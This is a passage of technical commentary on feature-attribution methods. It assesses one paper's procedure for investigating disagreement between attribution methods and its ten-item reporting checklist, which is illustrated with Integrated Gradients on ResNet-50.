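The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what one can infer from complete and linear methods. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but it does not show that. Their procedure for investigating a disagreement is still sound. One first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and their treatment of absent features. Next, one measures each method's numerical error against a run with many more steps or samples. The methods really disagree only if all of this matches.

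They also propose a ten-item checklist for publications that use attributions. The right-hand column below summarises their illustration, Integrated Gradients on an image classifier.

| Item | What to report | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and output | ResNet-50, score of the predicted class before conversion to a probability |
| 2 | Features, grouping and display | Single pixels |
| 3 | Baseline or baseline distribution | The image blurred with a standard deviation of 30 pixels |
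| 4 | How features count as absent | Values from the single baseline |
| 5 | Path or sampling scheme | Straight line, 200 steps |
| 6 | Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and others |
| 7 | Numerical error and randomness | Error below 1 percent compared with 2,000 steps |
| 8 | Whether scores change when the model's weights are randomised | They do |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion score of 0.74; sensitivity to small input changes of 0.18 |
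| 10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | Zero gradients at inactive ReLUs; unrealistic images along the path |

The illustration gives an insertion score without naming the filler, and given the findings in *Back to the Baseline*, such a score means little on its own. The checklist also omits the zero-at-baseline test. It would fit in item 7, which could give the largest score found when the explicand equals the baseline and the gap between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x'). If the publication includes a rescaled heat map, item 2 should give the score that corresponds to full colour.
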